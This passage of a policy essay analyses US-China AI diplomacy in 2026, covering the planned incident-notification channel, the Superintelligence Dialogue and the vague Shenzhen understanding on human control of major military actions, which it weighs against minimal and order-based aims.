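This is good evidence for the minimalist premise that fewer countries will sign an agreement if it covers more, though there are other possible explanations. Xi may have preferred to deal with the United States as an equal instead of signing a document that American allies had organised. He may also have wanted a friendly last meeting with Biden, who was about to leave office.

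The promise required little change from the United States, which had already adopted the policy in 2022. Nobody can check whether China keeps it, because warning and command systems are among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets. If the promise holds, it removes one route to accidental nuclear war but does not change the arsenals or the AI race.

### From a protocol to a dialogue

During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would establish a protocol for AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that he thought the discussions were going well because the United States was "in the lead", and that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he also said the United States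 would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

Carr would have recognised this. If both countries face the same danger, it should be worth discussing whichever of them leads, and a protocol that carries American values to the world does more than address that danger. The next month Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

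By September the protocol had become a proposal for a "notification mechanism" covering AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent told reporters in New York on 20 September, after talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, adds that Xinhua's account of the talks mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

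The summit followed four days later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. The two governments also agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. Yet on 3 October, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described a proposal. The leaders had apparently agreed to create a channel but left officials to decide what form it would take.

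Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in his New York speech on 10 November. It was meant to guard against shared risks and to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the text the Treasury released, lists three things he expected from it:

- an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before their release
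- an exchange on how to keep human judgment in command of the technology
- a direct channel for prompt alerts about serious incidents involving either country's models

All three fit a minimal aim. Preventing misunderstanding could also serve order, if Bessent also meant small misunderstandings that would damage relations without killing anyone. None of the three limits what either country may build. The United States could share its testing methods with China and still release a model that did badly on the tests.

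He presented this modest approach as realistic. According to The Straits Times, he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences but could show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

### What the incident channel leaves open

Governments that set up a communication channel also need to agree on when to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1971, in terms specific enough for an officer to know when to send a message. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to warn each other if their radars picked up unidentified objects, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would leave their own territory in the other's direction.

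The United States and China have published nothing comparable for AI. Analysts disagree about whether intrusions should count as incidents or only serious damage should. Melanie Sisson of Brookings instead separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has reason to report the accidents and hide the attacks. The affected country may be unable to tell which it has suffered, so it would have to decide how far to believe a message that calls the intrusion an accident.

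Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Sisson thought news of anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach the two leaders, which implies at least two levels of alert.

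Triolo also expected the channel's durability to depend on how it protects sensitive information. Suppose an American agent gets into a Chinese power company through an unknown software flaw. The agent's own logs might be the best proof that this was an accident. But sharing them would reveal the agent's capabilities and the flaw, which American intelligence might want to use. The American official on duty probably couldn't send a convincing message without disclosing some of this information.

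A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001 and landed on Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have tended to treat contact in a crisis as something the other side must earn, while American officials want it most when relations are worst. Calls on an AI channel could also go unanswered unless the two governments agreed that technical staff would respond regardless of politics.

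### Humans and "major" military actions

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November covers more than the Lima statement but is less precise. Bessent gave several versions of it in one interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human.

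A general might approve a campaign, after which AI systems choose and strike two thousand targets over a week without asking anyone. This would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation, but it would plainly break the first. Whether it broke the second would depend on whether two thousand strikes count as one major action or many minor ones. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack.

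Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. American policy already requires commanders to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could claim to comply without changing anything. The Pentagon appears to be planning for more autonomy. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

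The understanding goes a little beyond the minimal aim because it covers major military actions as well as the use of nuclear weapons. If an AI system started a border clash that ended after forty deaths, both leaders could say that their understanding had failed, but no one would have breached the Lima statement, because no nuclear weapon had been used. The understanding is also harder to define, since people can disagree about what counts as a major military action more easily than about whether a nuclear launch has occurred.

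Back in Washington, Trump worried that the technology might be "too super" and announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". At the same appearance, he said that "whoever wins SI wins". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

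### Strategic stability, outside the AI terms

The leaders also agreed to seek order in their relationship, but did not connect this aim to AI. In September they committed themselves to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" founded on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to the fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times. They had first announced this framework in May. In November China's foreign ministry said the two sides would draw up an action plan for it. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the ministry gave no details or timetable.

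American arms controllers normally use "strategic stability" for a condition in which neither nuclear power gains by striking first. Chinese commentators used it much more broadly after Shenzhen. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, called economic ties the "anchor" of the relationship. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability, and treated Trump's statement that he does not support Taiwanese independence as an important part of the talks. An American general might think that arming Taiwan stabilizes the relationship by deterring a war, while Xi would call the same weapons a threat to stability.

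Some arrangements between the United States and China are more concrete than anything they have agreed on AI. The two governments have set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which has identified $30 billion of goods in each direction for better tariff treatment. The September talks also covered a memorandum on how their militaries communicate in a crisis. In Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", wording that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. The three leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) says that three-way negotiations are neither fair nor realistic for now, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'.

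So the leaders have chosen something like the parallel agreements described earlier. Their talks on AI in Shenzhen survived the new chip rule, which is limited evidence that this approach can work. China's official account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. Had the two governments negotiated chips and AI safety together, Beijing might have demanded the rule's withdrawal before making any progress on safety.

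The drawback is that no part of the arrangement deals with the shift in power that AI might bring. If Trump is right that whoever wins in AI wins, the race is the largest threat to a stable relationship, but the AI dialogue does not limit it and the announced stability measures do not cover it. The American position has been consistent, and Bessent was still insisting on the American lead after Shenzhen. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Such a minimal aim suits a leading state, which gets protection from accidents without giving up any of its lead.

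### Minimal terms or merely vague ones?

The AI terms that Trump and Xi have announced mostly concern accidents, misuse and loss of human control. A minimalist can fairly say that the two governments found common ground there in a year when they were fighting over chips, trade and espionage. But they also agreed on strategic stability, which is plainly an aim of order. The main difference is that they kept it separate from the AI terms.

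The vagueness of the texts explains more of the record. No text that both the United States and China have accepted limits AI, requires inspections or penalises breaches, so their signatures are poor evidence of restraint. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States is sincere, and that a sincere government would sign a vague pledge 95 per cent of the time and an insincere one 90 per cent. A US signature should then raise China's estimate only to about 51 per cent. If the pledge came with inspections that a sincere government would accept 80 per cent of the time and an insincere one 20 per cent, a signature should raise the estimate to 80 per cent.

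Vague wording has not always won American support. The United States refused the Paris statement, which required almost nothing, and voted against a UN panel that can only summarise research. It accepted talks with China in which it keeps control of every decision. It seems to object to international authority as much as to regulation. The MIRI draft is closer to the American position on authority than one might expect, because it would give the United States a veto, but the two are very far apart on limits.

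Governments also change their minds, so this record is a weak guide to what they could accept later. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, after a series of technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, he was promising joint guardrails. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The Shenzhen understanding went slightly further within two months, though only verbally.

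Beijing may want to keep these talks going without a result. Kuo Yu-jen, who studies China at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, said the summits had achieved Xi's goal of "dragging things out". China is behind in chips and is building its own, so prolonged talks give it time to catch up. If that is the motive, Xi has little reason to accept a limit that would keep China behind.

### The road to Miami

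Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi plans to attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). Any result on AI may have little to do with the G20 itself. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had stripped down the group's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

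In Miami, they could make the existing terms more useful without adopting a new aim. They could write a single page that lists the incidents that require a call, names the office in each capital that must answer, and sets a time limit. Putting the Shenzhen understanding in writing would be harder, because they would have to choose between Bessent's versions of it.
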